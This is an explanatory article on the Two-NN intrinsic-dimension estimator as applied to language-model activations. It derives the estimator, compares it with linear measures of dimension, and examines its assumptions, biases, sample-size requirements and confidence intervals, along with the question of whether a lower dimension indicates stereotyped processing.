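# Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Activations as a Measure of Stereotyped Processing, and the Reliability of the Two-NN Estimator

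## What is the intrinsic dimension of a model's activations, and why link it to stereotyped processing?

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the set locally, regardless of how many coordinates each point has. Researchers now apply this idea from geometry and statistics to neural networks, where each point is a snapshot of the network's activations on one input. They often estimate ID with Two-NN, a method that uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Some of them interpret a low ID as a sign that the network's internal process is tightly constrained. This reading easily leads to the claim that if ID is lower in one condition than in another, such as for one type of prompt or one version of a model, then the model's processing in that condition is more stereotyped, meaning that its computation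 varies less from input to input.

### Activations as points in space

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from those of the layer before. An activation is the list that a network computes at one layer for one token or input. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OPT) in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. All four models have 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

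Just as two numbers locate a point on a map and three locate a point in a room, an activation's 4,096 numbers locate a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The distance between two points is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Running ten thousand prompts through the model and keeping one activation per prompt from the same layer gives a cloud of ten thousand points. The cloud's ambient dimension is the number of coordinates, 4,096, which is set by the model's architecture and doesn't depend on the prompts.

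The cloud can be much simpler than the space around it. If a sheet of paper covered in dots is bent into a wave, locating a dot in the room takes three numbers, but locating it on the paper takes only two. The ambient dimension is three and the intrinsic dimension is two, and bending the sheet doesn't change its intrinsic dimension. Similarly, if ten underlying quantities account for all the variation in a set of activations, the points lie on a bent ten-dimensional sheet inside the 4,096-dimensional space.

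Mathematicians call a smooth sheet like this, of any dimension, a manifold. The manifold hypothesis is the idea that much real high-dimensional data, including images and text, lies on or near a manifold of far lower dimension. Many researchers think this partly explains deep learning's success, since a network that can adapt to a few dimensions avoids the difficulty of learning in thousands. But the hypothesis is still debated, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. Published estimates for language models are low. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran five models on samples from three text collections and got IDs on the order of ten, against an ambient dimension of 4,096.

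### Dimension as a rate of growth

The number of coordinates needed is hard to measure because we observe only the points, not the surface they lie on, and a finite set of points does not determine a surface. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a one-dimensional curve can pass through every point of any dataset if it twists enough. It concludes that intrinsic dimension is a property of the support of the underlying distribution, meaning the region where the process that generates the points can place them, and not of the dataset itself.

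A definition that suits this view is the pointwise dimension. Pick a dot on the sheet and draw a small ball of radius r around it. Double the radius, and the ball takes in four times as much paper, so a new dot is about four times as likely to land inside. On a thread, doubling the radius would only double that probability, and in a solid block it would multiply it by eight. In general the probability mass P in a small ball B(x, r) around a point x grows roughly as c · r^d, where c is a constant and d is the dimension. Take logarithms of both sides, divide by log r, and let r shrink. The term with c fades away, because log r grows without limit in size, and d is left:

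d(x) = lim (r → 0) log P(B(x, r)) / log r

Schulte and Rügamer show that this is the quantity that Two-NN and its close relatives aim at.

*On consistent estimation of dimension values* (2024) points out that the pointwise dimension depends on the probability distribution of the data as well as the shape of the region, and can differ from point to point. For example, a cloud that is part thread and part sheet has dimension one in some places and two in others, and a single figure for the whole cloud blends the two.

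An estimate of intrinsic dimension also depends on scale. The formula takes a limit as the ball around a point shrinks to nothing, but a finite sample has no other points inside a small enough ball. Any estimate therefore describes the data at some larger scale, set by how far apart the sampled points are and how many neighbours the method uses. A sheet of paper, for example, is a solid block of fibres below a tenth of a millimetre, and a tightly rolled poster looks roughly like a line from across the street. Cheng and colleagues note that noise tends to hide the true dimension of data at small scales, while curvature can distort the estimate at large ones. For language models, the strict limit is uninformative. A model with a finite vocabulary can receive only countably many finite texts, so its activations form a countable set of isolated values, and Schulte and Rügamer prove that the dimension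 of such a set is exactly zero. A reported intrinsic dimension of 12 for a layer of a language model can therefore only describe its activations at some scale above that limit.

### Linear measures, and why they disagree

Principal component analysis is an older way to count the directions in which a cloud of points spreads. It finds the straight line along which the cloud spreads most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Each of these principal components has a variance λ, an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix. One measure of dimension is the number of components needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience and call the resulting count the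 embedding dimension.

The participation ratio does without a threshold:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If D components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly D. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18, or 2. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny component barely changes the ratio but raises the strict rank of the matrix by one.

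Both of these measures are linear: they count the straight directions the whole cloud extends along. ID instead counts the directions a point can move in while staying on the manifold. For example, *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that a point on a circle can move only clockwise or counter-clockwise, so the circle's ID is 1. But points spread evenly around the circle vary equally along two axes, so their participation ratio is 2.

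Warping the circle widens the gap. Let t be the angle, and give each point the coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, up to cos 50t and sin 50t. All hundred coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio is 100. But t alone still determines every point, so the intrinsic dimension is still one. Brains contain similar structures. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from the cells that track head direction in mice, where the population's activity formed a ring with one intrinsic dimension, twisted through many linear dimensions. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, studied populations in which each neuron responds most to its own preferred value of a stimulus and less to values further away. They proved that the number of linear dimensions needed to hold 80% of the variance grows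 at least exponentially with the number of stimulus variables, and can reach many thousands even when there are few variables.

The participation ratio can also be lower than the ID. A cigar-shaped cloud with variances of 100, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of about 1.04, but its ID is three because its points vary in all three directions at a fine enough scale. So neither number bounds the other. Neither measures the cloud's size, since halving every distance leaves both unchanged.

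In language models, the estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) of activations is far lower than their linear dimension. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured both on the same activations, using sets of 10,000 short sentences. Two-NN gave an ID on the order of ten, but explaining 99% of the variance took on the order of a thousand principal components. As the models grew wider, the number of components rose in proportion to the ambient dimension, while the estimated ID stayed nearly flat. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) concludes more generally that manifold dimension, covariance rank and effective rank are different properties and need not agree. A finding that "dimensionality" fell is therefore hard to use without knowing which of these fell.

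### Which cloud, and which dimension

With language models, unlike image models, we also have to choose how to build the point cloud from the activations. A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation at every layer, and there are two common approaches.

A last-token cloud has one point per prompt, taken at the prompt's final token. Cheng and colleagues built theirs from sets of 10,000 sequences of 20 words. They used the final token because, in the models they studied, each token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last activation has information about the whole sequence. The model also uses this activation to predict the next token.

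A token cloud has one point per token, all from a single prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues used prompts of 1,024 tokens and computed a separate ID for each. They give typical IDs of around 10 for token clouds and around 40 for last-token clouds. Shuffling the words of a text raises the ID of its token cloud, but Cheng and colleagues found that shuffled text lowers the ID of last-token clouds. Viswanathan and colleagues explain this difference by saying that a token cloud reflects how the parts of one text relate to each other, while a last-token cloud mostly reflects the mixture of texts in the collection.

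Stereotyped processing, as defined above, concerns variation from input to input, which the last-token cloud samples directly. A token cloud could help answer a related question, whether the model processes successive tokens of one text alike, but a result from one kind of cloud does not carry over to the other.

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) uses "intrinsic dimension" for a different quantity, which concerns a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) rather than its activations. The paper restricts training to a randomly chosen subspace with only d free directions, and raises d until the network performs nearly as well as it does with all its weights free. That value of d is the intrinsic dimension of the training problem. Cheng and colleagues connect low values of this dimension to LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning large models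 efficiently by learning only a small, low-rank change to the weights. Because this dimension measures how many free directions a task needs during training, it does not show how varied a finished model's activations are.

### The claim

If a model processes its inputs in a more stereotyped way in one condition than in another, its computation varies in fewer independent ways from input to input. Its activations then vary along fewer independent directions, so an estimator applied to them returns a lower intrinsic dimension. In practice, researchers reason in the opposite direction, inferring more stereotyped processing from the lower estimate.

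No study seems to have tested the whole chain, but recent papers make closely related claims. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, describe ID as a common tool for probing how "spread out" or constrained a model's hidden states are. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) follows the sequence of activations at each layer as a model responds to a stimulus, finds that in many cases the ID settles below ten, and takes this as evidence that compact manifolds constrain the model's internal states while it reasons. Such a sequence is closer to a token cloud than to a last-token cloud. Conversely, *EVA* (2026), on a model of the immune system, takes a higher Two-NN estimate to suggest "richer and more diverse feature encoding".

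The inference from a Two-NN estimate to stereotyped processing can fail because of the estimator, the inputs or the interpretation. Two-NN uses a finite sample and makes assumptions about how the points are distributed, so its estimate may differ from the actual intrinsic dimension of the activations, and the size of the error may differ between two conditions.

Activations vary partly because prompts do. Lee and colleagues wrote a grammar with 12 word slots, then tied neighbouring slots together to reduce the number of independent choices in a sentence from 12 to 6, 4 or 3. They expected the ID of the activations to follow the number of choices, even though the model was unchanged. More repetitive prompts in one condition could lower the ID estimate in the same way.

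Even a correct ID, computed from well-matched inputs, describes only where one layer's activations lie, so inferring how the model computes takes a further argument. Jazayeri and Ostojic, writing about brains, propose that intrinsic dimension reflects which variables a population of neurons encodes, while embedding dimension reveals how the population processes them. If the same division holds in language models, a change in processing might change the linear measures of dimension but not the ID.

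## How does Two-NN turn neighbour distances into a dimension?

Two-NN uses each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours to estimate the pointwise dimension, the rate at which the probability inside a small ball grows with its radius. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced the method in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). They used so few neighbours because the density and curvature of a point cloud change little over such short distances.

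For any point in the cloud, r₁ is the distance to its nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to its second nearest. The neighbour ratio μ is r₂/r₁, which is at least 1. The more dimensions the points spread over, the closer this ratio tends to be to 1, and under simple assumptions an exact formula describes how close it tends to be.

### From shell volumes to the neighbour ratio

Suppose points lie at random and independently on a flat d-dimensional surface, with an average of ρ points in every unit of volume (length if d is 1, area if d is 2, and so on). This arrangement is a homogeneous Poisson process.

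Pick one point and grow a ball around it. A ball of radius r has volume ω · r^d, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The ball reaches the nearest neighbour when its volume is

v₁ = ω · r₁^d

and before it reaches the second neighbour it takes in a further shell, of volume

v₂ = ω · (r₂^d − r₁^d)

The volumes v₁ and v₂ are random, and Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, derives their distribution by dividing a region of volume v into n tiny cells. Each cell contains a point with probability ρv/n, so the probability that all of them are empty is (1 − ρv/n)^n, which approaches e^(−ρv) as the cells shrink. This limit is the probability that the ball grows past volume v without meeting a neighbour, so v₁ follows an exponential distribution with rate ρ. The volume v₂ follows the same distribution, independently of v₁,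 because the number of points in one region doesn't depend on the number in another.

Now take the ratio R = v₂/v₁. If v₁ equals v, then R exceeds some number t when the shell is larger than t · v, which happens with probability e^(−ρtv). Averaging over all the values that v₁ can take gives

P(R > t) = ∫₀^∞ ρe^(−ρv) · e^(−ρtv) dv = 1 / (1 + t)

The density ρ has cancelled. In a cloud twice as dense, both volumes are half as large on average, and their ratio behaves just as before. The constant ω cancels too, since dividing the two volumes gives R = μ^d − 1. So μ exceeds a number m exactly when R exceeds m^d − 1, which has probability 1/m^d. The probability that the neighbour ratio is at most μ is therefore

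F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

This is a Pareto distribution, and the only unknown in it is the dimension.

We can check this result by fixing the position of the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to it. The ratio is more than 2 if the nearest neighbour falls in the inner ball of half the radius, which has (1/2)^d of the volume. This happens a quarter of the time on a plane, but only about one time in a thousand in ten dimensions. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.017 in forty, so in high dimensions the estimate depends on very small differences between the ratio and 1.

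### Fitting the line

Rearranging the formula and taking natural logarithms gives a straight line through the origin with slope d:

−ln(1 − F(μ)) = d · ln μ

Facco and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of points.
2. For each of the N points, find r₁ and r₂ and compute μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest and give the i-th ratio the value F = i/N, the fraction of ratios up to and including it.
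4. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, with one dot for each ratio.
5. Fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated ID.

The largest ratio has F = 1 and would need the logarithm of zero, so it has no place on the plot. The other large ratios cause a subtler problem. A least-squares line through the origin gives each dot a weight that grows with the square of its distance along the horizontal axis, so a handful of very large ratios can set the slope almost by themselves. Facco and colleagues therefore discard the largest 10% of ratios before fitting. They compared the results with and without this step on three sets of 2,500 points:

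| Data | True dimension | All ratios | Largest 10% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform cube | 14 | 14.09 | 13.91 |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Cauchy data | 20 | 6.05 | 22.16 |

They joined opposite faces of the cube so that it had no edges. The Swiss roll is a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. In the Cauchy data, the distance of a point from the centre follows a very heavy-tailed distribution, so a few points lie far from the others. The second neighbour of such a point can easily be much further away than the first, and a few of these large distance ratios lowered the estimate from about 20 to 6. Trimming corrected most of this error, though the estimate was still about 11% too high, and it made little difference to the other two datasets.

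Trimming is harmless on well-behaved data because each remaining ratio keeps its rank in the full sample, so the remaining dots still lie on the same line. Software may not keep those ranks. *intRinsic* (Denti, 2023) describes a package for the programming language R and applies its line fit to 1,000 points from a Swiss roll. The estimate was 1.97 with no trimming, 2.25 after discarding 1% of the ratios and 3.00 after discarding 10%. Denti explains that heavy trimming removes information about the tail of the distribution. But a difference in ranking probably accounts for most of the gap from Facco and colleagues' stable 2.01. In Denti's plot of the trimmed data, −ln(1 − F) still runs up to about 6, whereas with ranks from the full sample it would stop at −ln(0.1), or 2.3. On ideal data, ranking the remaining 90% among themselves makes the line about 45% too steep, which would turn a dimension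 of 2 into 2.9.

### The likelihood forms

We can also estimate d without fitting a line, by asking which value makes the observed ratios most probable. Differentiating F gives the probability density of a single ratio, d · μ^(−(d+1)). If the ratios are independent, the density of the whole set is the product of N such terms, which *Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension* (2020) writes as

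P(μ₁, …, μ_N | d) = d^N · ∏ μᵢ^(−(d+1))

Its logarithm is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives N/d = Σ ln μᵢ, and so the maximum-likelihood estimate is

d̂ = N / Σ ln μᵢ

In other words, the average log ratio estimates 1/d, and we take its reciprocal. The reciprocal of a noisy average tends to come out too high, here by a factor of N/(N − 1). Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give the version that removes this bias:

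d̂ = (N − 1) / Σ ln μᵢ

For example, a cloud of five points might have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470, which sum to 1.097. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 5/1.097 = 4.56, and the corrected one is 4/1.097 = 3.65. A line fitted to the four dots that can be plotted has a slope of 5.27. With so few points, the choice of formula matters a great deal, but sampling error matters more. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 9.3. With 10,000 points, the correction changes the estimate by 0.01%.

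Trimming needs more care with these formulas than with the line fit. The formulas don't use ranks, so if we discard the largest ratios and apply a formula unchanged, the sum loses its largest terms without any correction. On ideal data, discarding the largest 10% makes the estimate about 34% too high, and discarding the largest 1% makes it about 5% too high. Two estimates labelled "Two-NN" can therefore differ by about a third on the same cloud because one comes from the line fit and the other from a trimmed likelihood.

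### The Levina-Bickel estimator

Two-NN builds on an older method, which Levina and Bickel proposed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004). They also treated the points near any given point as a homogeneous Poisson process, but used its k nearest neighbours instead of two. If r_j is the distance from x to its j-th neighbour, their estimate of the dimension at x is

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(r_k / r_j) ]^(−1)

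where the sum runs over the k − 1 nearest neighbours. With k = 2 the sum has only one term, and the estimate is 1/ln μ.

The methods differ in how they combine the points. Levina and Bickel average the local estimates, which works badly at k = 2 because a point with a ratio very close to 1 produces an enormous value. Under the Pareto distribution, 1/ln μ has no finite average. For the five ratios above, the values of 1/ln μ run from 2.1 to 20.5 and average 8.39, almost twice the maximum-likelihood estimate. Levina and Bickel also found unreasonably high estimates in their simulations when k was very small, so they averaged the results for k from 10 to 20.

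David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani suggested averaging the inverses of the local estimates and inverting the result. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) uses this version throughout. At k = 2, the estimate is N / Σ ln μ. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same rule follows from the likelihood for any number of neighbours, so the two methods belong to one family.

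Using more neighbours reduces the variance of a local estimate, which is d²/(k − 3) for k neighbours by Levina and Bickel's approximation. But the density then has to be roughly constant out to the k-th neighbour, whereas Two-NN requires this only out to the second. Gride makes a similar trade-off by taking the ratio of distances to more remote neighbours.

### What the derivation assumes

The proof assumes the same density everywhere, which real data never has. In practice, the density only has to be nearly constant between a point and its second neighbour, a condition that Denti and colleagues call local homogeneity. This condition becomes easier to meet as the sample grows, because the second neighbour moves closer. Facco and colleagues checked this on samples of 20 to 25,000 points from uniform cubes, spheres, and Gaussian and Cauchy distributions, in dimensions 2, 5 and 10. The estimates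 appeared to approach the true dimension in every case, and faster when the dimension was low.

In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) study an estimator that uses the same ratios as Two-NN in a different formula. They prove that the average of −ln(ln μ) over the cloud converges to ln d + 0.577 as the sample grows, for any density on a smooth manifold that stays between two positive bounds. They note that earlier work showed that the limit of the Levina-Bickel estimator is also independent of density. With enough data, then, a difference in density between two conditions cannot by itself create a difference in estimated ID. The result holds only in the limit, so it gives no guarantee for a few thousand activations.

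Edges break local homogeneity even if the density is smooth elsewhere, because part of the ball around a point near an edge contains no data. Facco and colleagues report that Two-NN overestimates the dimension of cubes with edges. Denti instead got a likelihood estimate that was too low for 500 points from a five-dimensional cube, at 4.46 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 4.87). The 1% of ratios that Denti discarded would, if anything, have raised this estimate. A low value is also consistent with the geometry, since a ball that is partly outside the cloud gains points more slowly than r^d as it grows.

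The surface must also be nearly flat out to the second neighbour. Otherwise the volume of data within distance r is not ω · r^d, because Two-NN measures distance in a straight line through the surrounding space, not along the surface. The Swiss roll meets this condition at 2,500 points because neighbouring points are much closer together than neighbouring turns of the roll. With far fewer points, some nearest neighbours would be on a different turn.

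Two-NN assumes that the points are independent draws from one distribution, and its likelihood also treats the ratios as independent. The ratios are not quite independent even when the points are, because two points can share a neighbour. This seems to matter little, as Denti and colleagues report in their 2021 paper that removing shared neighbours hardly changes the estimates. Dependence between the points is a more serious problem for language models. In a token cloud, successive points are not independent because the model computes each activation partly from the tokens before it. Last-token clouds are closer to independent if the prompts come from unrelated texts, but not if many are variants of a few templates.

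Two-NN also assumes that the whole cloud has one dimension. Denti tested this assumption by pooling 500 points each from Gaussian clouds of dimension 1, 3 and 5. The line fit gave 1.46 and the likelihood form 1.83, both well below the average of 3. The likelihood form averages 1/d across the points, so low-dimensional groups affect it disproportionately. If a tenth of a cloud had dimension 1 and the rest had dimension 10, it would return about 5.3. A lower estimate in one condition could therefore come from a small subset of the inputs, with no change in how the model represents the others. The plot of −ln(1 − F) against ln μ can help reveal such a mixture. In Denti's pooled data the dots followed a bent path, while a single Pareto distribution would have produced a straight line.

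Noise can also distort the estimate, because the derivation assumes that every point lies exactly on the manifold. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points from a spiral in three dimensions, which has an ID of 1, and added random noise to each coordinate. Two-NN gave an estimate of 2.99, because the noise spread nearby points out in all three directions.

If the Pareto formula is in doubt, MiND_KL can estimate the dimension without it. This method, described by Binnie and colleagues, compares the observed neighbour distances with those in random samples from a ball of each candidate dimension and picks the dimension that matches best.

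Finally, no two points can coincide, because r₁ would then be zero and the ratio undefined. Denti's package deletes duplicates and issues a warning. This is sensible for most data, but it can remove evidence of stereotyped processing before estimation. A model that gave exactly the same activation for many different inputs would be an extreme case of stereotypy. Reporting the number of duplicates deleted in each condition would preserve this evidence.

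### Which changes to the cloud matter

Moving or rotating the whole cloud doesn't change any distances, so the estimate stays the same. Scaling the cloud uniformly doesn't change the estimate either, because it multiplies r₁ and r₂ by the same factor, which cancels in μ. Hadfield lists all three invariances among the properties any sensible measure of ID should have, and Ong and colleagues call scale invariance a key property of any ID estimator. For a statistician, scale invariance is a strength because the estimate doesn't depend on the units of measurement.

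It also limits what Two-NN can show about stereotyped processing. Suppose that in one condition all of a model's activations move nine-tenths of the way towards their common average. The model then responds to different inputs with much more similar activations, which is a natural meaning of "more stereotyped", but the estimated ID does not change.

Changing the definition of distance can change the estimate. Facco and colleagues analysed 9,512 simulated shapes of a small RNA molecule using two common measures of the distance between shapes, and estimated a dimension of about 9.5 with one and 8.5 with the other. On Denti's five-dimensional cube, ordinary straight-line distance gave 4.46, while Canberra distance, which divides the difference in each coordinate by the combined size of the two values, gave 5.02.

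Stretching the cloud unevenly can also change the estimate, because it can change which points are nearest neighbours and how far away they are. The true dimension stays the same unless the stretch flattens a direction completely, but whether the estimate changes depends on how thin the cloud becomes compared with the spacing of its points. Levina and Bickel tested their own estimator on a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud, raising the correlation between the coordinates so that the cloud narrowed from a ball towards a line. The estimate stayed near five until the correlation was very close to 1. The participation ratio of the same cloud falls from 5 to 2.5 at a correlation of only 0.5.

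Levina and Bickel's result depended heavily on the number of points when the correlation was close to 1. A sample of 100 looked like a line, while 2,000 points were dense enough to fill the narrow space around it. Two-NN should behave similarly, but its smaller neighbourhoods should let it detect thinner directions. A model's activations could therefore lose most of their variation in several directions with little effect on the estimated ID, until those directions became about as narrow as the gap between neighbouring points. If they narrowed further, the estimate would drop, and collecting more prompts could raise it again.

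## How reliable is Two-NN on small samples?

A small sample makes a Two-NN estimate noisier, and we can calculate how much from the Pareto distribution of the neighbour ratios. Neighbours are also further apart in a small sample, so the estimate describes the data at a coarser scale, where the dimension may be different. Collecting more points therefore reduces the random error but can also change the quantity being estimated.

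### Random error

If a neighbour ratio μ follows the Pareto distribution with dimension d, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The standard deviation of an exponential variable equals its mean, so a single log ratio says very little about d. Averaging N independent log ratios divides the standard deviation by √N. The relative error of the average is then 1/√N, and taking the reciprocal to get d leaves the relative error about the same. Denti and colleagues give an exact variance for the bias-corrected likelihood estimate, which for Two-NN is

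Var(d̂) = d² / (N − 2)

With 50 points and an ID of 10, the standard error is 10/√48, or about 1.4. Two samples of 50 points from the same cloud would give estimates at least 2 apart about a third of the time. The standard error falls to 0.3 with 1,000 points and to 0.1 with 10,000. If the Pareto model is right, the line fit has at least as much random error as maximum likelihood in large samples, because no well-behaved estimator has less.

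These errors set the sample size needed to detect a difference between two conditions. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The two thresholds from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the standard error of ln d̂ is about 1/√N in each condition, so the number of points needed per condition is

N ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln(d₁/d₂))²

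| ID in one condition | ID in the other | Points needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 33 |
| 10 | 8 | 320 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6,000 |

Only the ratio of the two dimensions matters, so telling 40 from 36 also takes about 1,400 points. With 50 points in each condition, the lower ID would have to be about 5.7 to be distinguished from 10 with the same probability. The last-token clouds of 10,000 prompts described earlier are large enough for fine distinctions, but a token cloud from a 50-token answer is too small.

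The formulas treat the N ratios as independent, but they are only approximately so. Two points that are each other's nearest neighbours have the same r₁, so their ratios tend to be large or small together. In a homogeneous cloud, two-thirds of the points on a line belong to such pairs, as do about half of the points in high dimensions. Other overlaps push two ratios in opposite directions. If a point is the nearest neighbour of its own second neighbour, the distance between them is r₂ for the first point and r₁ for the second, so a larger distance raises the first ratio and lowers the second. The net effect on the standard error is hard to derive, so 1/√N is an approximation.

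Penrose and Yukich (2011), in *Limit theory for point processes in manifolds*, studied the dependence between neighbouring points for the Levina-Bickel estimator. They left out points whose furthest neighbour in the calculation was more than a fixed distance away. They proved that if the estimator uses at least seven neighbours, its variance still shrinks in proportion to 1/N and its errors approach a normal distribution. Two-NN uses too few neighbours for the theorem to apply, but the result suggests that the dependence changes the size of the error but not the rate at which it falls.

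### Getting an interval

The Pareto model also gives a confidence interval. If the ratios are independent, 2d · Σ ln μ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom. Dividing its 2.5% and 97.5% points by 2 Σ ln μ gives a 95% interval for d. For 50 points and an estimate of 10, the interval runs from 7.6 to 13.2, and it is lopsided because the estimate is a reciprocal.

This interval is reliable only to the extent that the Pareto model fits the data. Researchers who don't want to rely on a model often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws N observations from the sample with replacement and recomputes the estimate to see how much it varies. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't work for Two-NN, because a point drawn twice has a copy of itself at distance zero, and Two-NN divides by the distance to the nearest neighbor.

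Repeats are almost unavoidable. As *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) notes, a standard bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original observations, and copies fill the remaining places. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gives the probability that m draws from n observations are all different:

m! · C(n, m) / n^m

where C(n, m) is the number of ways of choosing m observations from n. For 50 draws from 50 points, this is about 3 in 10²¹. Even 50 draws from 1,000 points contain a repeat about 71% of the time. Software that deletes duplicates would avoid the error message, but it would then be estimating the dimension from about 63% of the points, at a coarser scale than the original sample.

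Subsampling without replacement avoids the duplicate points that a bootstrap creates. Péter, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation*, chose it because duplicates would distort the distribution of distances that most such estimators assume. *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models* (2024) rejects the bootstrap for the same reason when estimating the difference between two distributions from nearest-neighbour distances. It instead draws 1,000 subsamples of n^(2/3) points each and corrects the spread of the resulting estimates for the difference in sample size.

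To approximate the standard error of a Two-NN estimate from N points, we would draw b of the points without replacement, find each point's two nearest neighbours again within the subsample, and compute the estimate. We would repeat this many times and multiply the standard deviation of the estimates by √(b/N). The subsamples have to be much smaller than the full sample, or they overlap so much that their spread is misleading.

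The n^(2/3) rule gives subsamples of 464 points from 10,000, but only about 14 from 50. Fourteen points are so far apart that the estimate may describe a different geometry, so the chi-squared interval is more practical for very small samples. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), subsampling is valid under very weak conditions but is usually less accurate than the bootstrap where the bootstrap works.

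None of these intervals accounts for bias. They show how much the estimate would vary across samples of the same size, but the average of those estimates may still be far from the dimension we want to measure.

### Sample size also sets the scale

In a d-dimensional cloud of N points, the typical distance from a point to its kth nearest neighbour is proportional to N^(−1/d). On a plane, keeping one point in a hundred makes neighbours ten times as far apart. In ten dimensions it makes them only 1.6 times as far apart, and doubling the distance requires keeping about one point in a thousand. Changing the sample size therefore covers a much narrower range of scales when the dimension is high.

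Ong and colleagues separated the effect of scale from that of random error. They tested their own estimator, which uses the same ratios as Two-NN, on 24 artificial manifolds of known dimension. With 2,500 points in total, the average error was 9.96%. When they found neighbours among 500,000 points but averaged only 2,500 of the ratios, the error fell to 6.88%. Averaging all 500,000 ratios reduced it slightly further, to 6.41%. Most of the improvement therefore came from closer neighbours rather than from averaging more ratios.

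Their figures for Two-NN on the same manifolds support the same conclusion. The average error was 13.5% with 625 points, 12.1% with 1,250, 11.0% with 2,500 and 10.2% with 5,000. Using eight times as many points therefore cut the error by only about a quarter. Purely random error would have fallen by almost two-thirds, to under 5%, so most of the error was bias. Much of that bias probably came from the high-dimensional manifolds, where Two-NN tends to underestimate the dimension.

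In the convergence tests described earlier, Facco and colleagues averaged the estimates from 200 samples at each size, from 20 to 25,000 points. This makes the estimator look more reliable than it would be in a single experiment. With 20 points in ten dimensions, the standard error is about 2.4 for one sample but under 0.2 for the average of 200. The averages therefore mainly show bias, while an estimate from one small sample also has random error. That error was especially large for small Cauchy samples, where outliers still had an effect after trimming.

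### Noise and plateaus

Larger samples usually reduce the bias from sparse sampling but increase the bias from noise. Facco and colleagues generated 50,000 points on a plane and added a little Gaussian noise in 20 other directions. They divided the points into blocks of equal size, estimated the dimension of each block and averaged the results, then repeated this for other block sizes. With very few points per block, the estimate fell towards 1, which they attribute to the fact that any two points lie on a line. It levelled off at 2, the dimension of the plane, at around 1,000 points per block and rose above 2 with more points.

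The estimate rises because a larger sample brings neighbours close enough for the noise to matter. On a unit square, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.016 away with 1,000 points but only 0.002 away with 50,000. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 in each of 20 directions separates two points by about 0.0013, which is small compared with 0.016 but more than half of 0.002. In the larger sample, a point's neighbours therefore differ from it noticeably in the noise directions as well as along the plane.

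This is why Facco and colleagues recommend looking for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. They take its height as the number of "soft" directions, those in which the data vary substantially. The position of the plateau depends on the noise, so no single sample size is right for every dataset. On a noisy Swiss roll, the plateau was again at 2, but it appeared at around 500 points with a noise level of 0.0001 and at around 100 points with twice as much noise.

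The effect of noise also depends on the number of spare dimensions, meaning those the surrounding space has beyond the data's own. Ong and colleagues list results for 2,500 points on spheres in an 11-dimensional space. For a six-dimensional sphere, Two-NN gave 5.85 without noise and 10.23 at the highest noise level in their table. For a ten-dimensional sphere, which leaves only one spare dimension, the estimate rose from 9.40 to 10.51. Language-model activations typically have thousands of spare dimensions.

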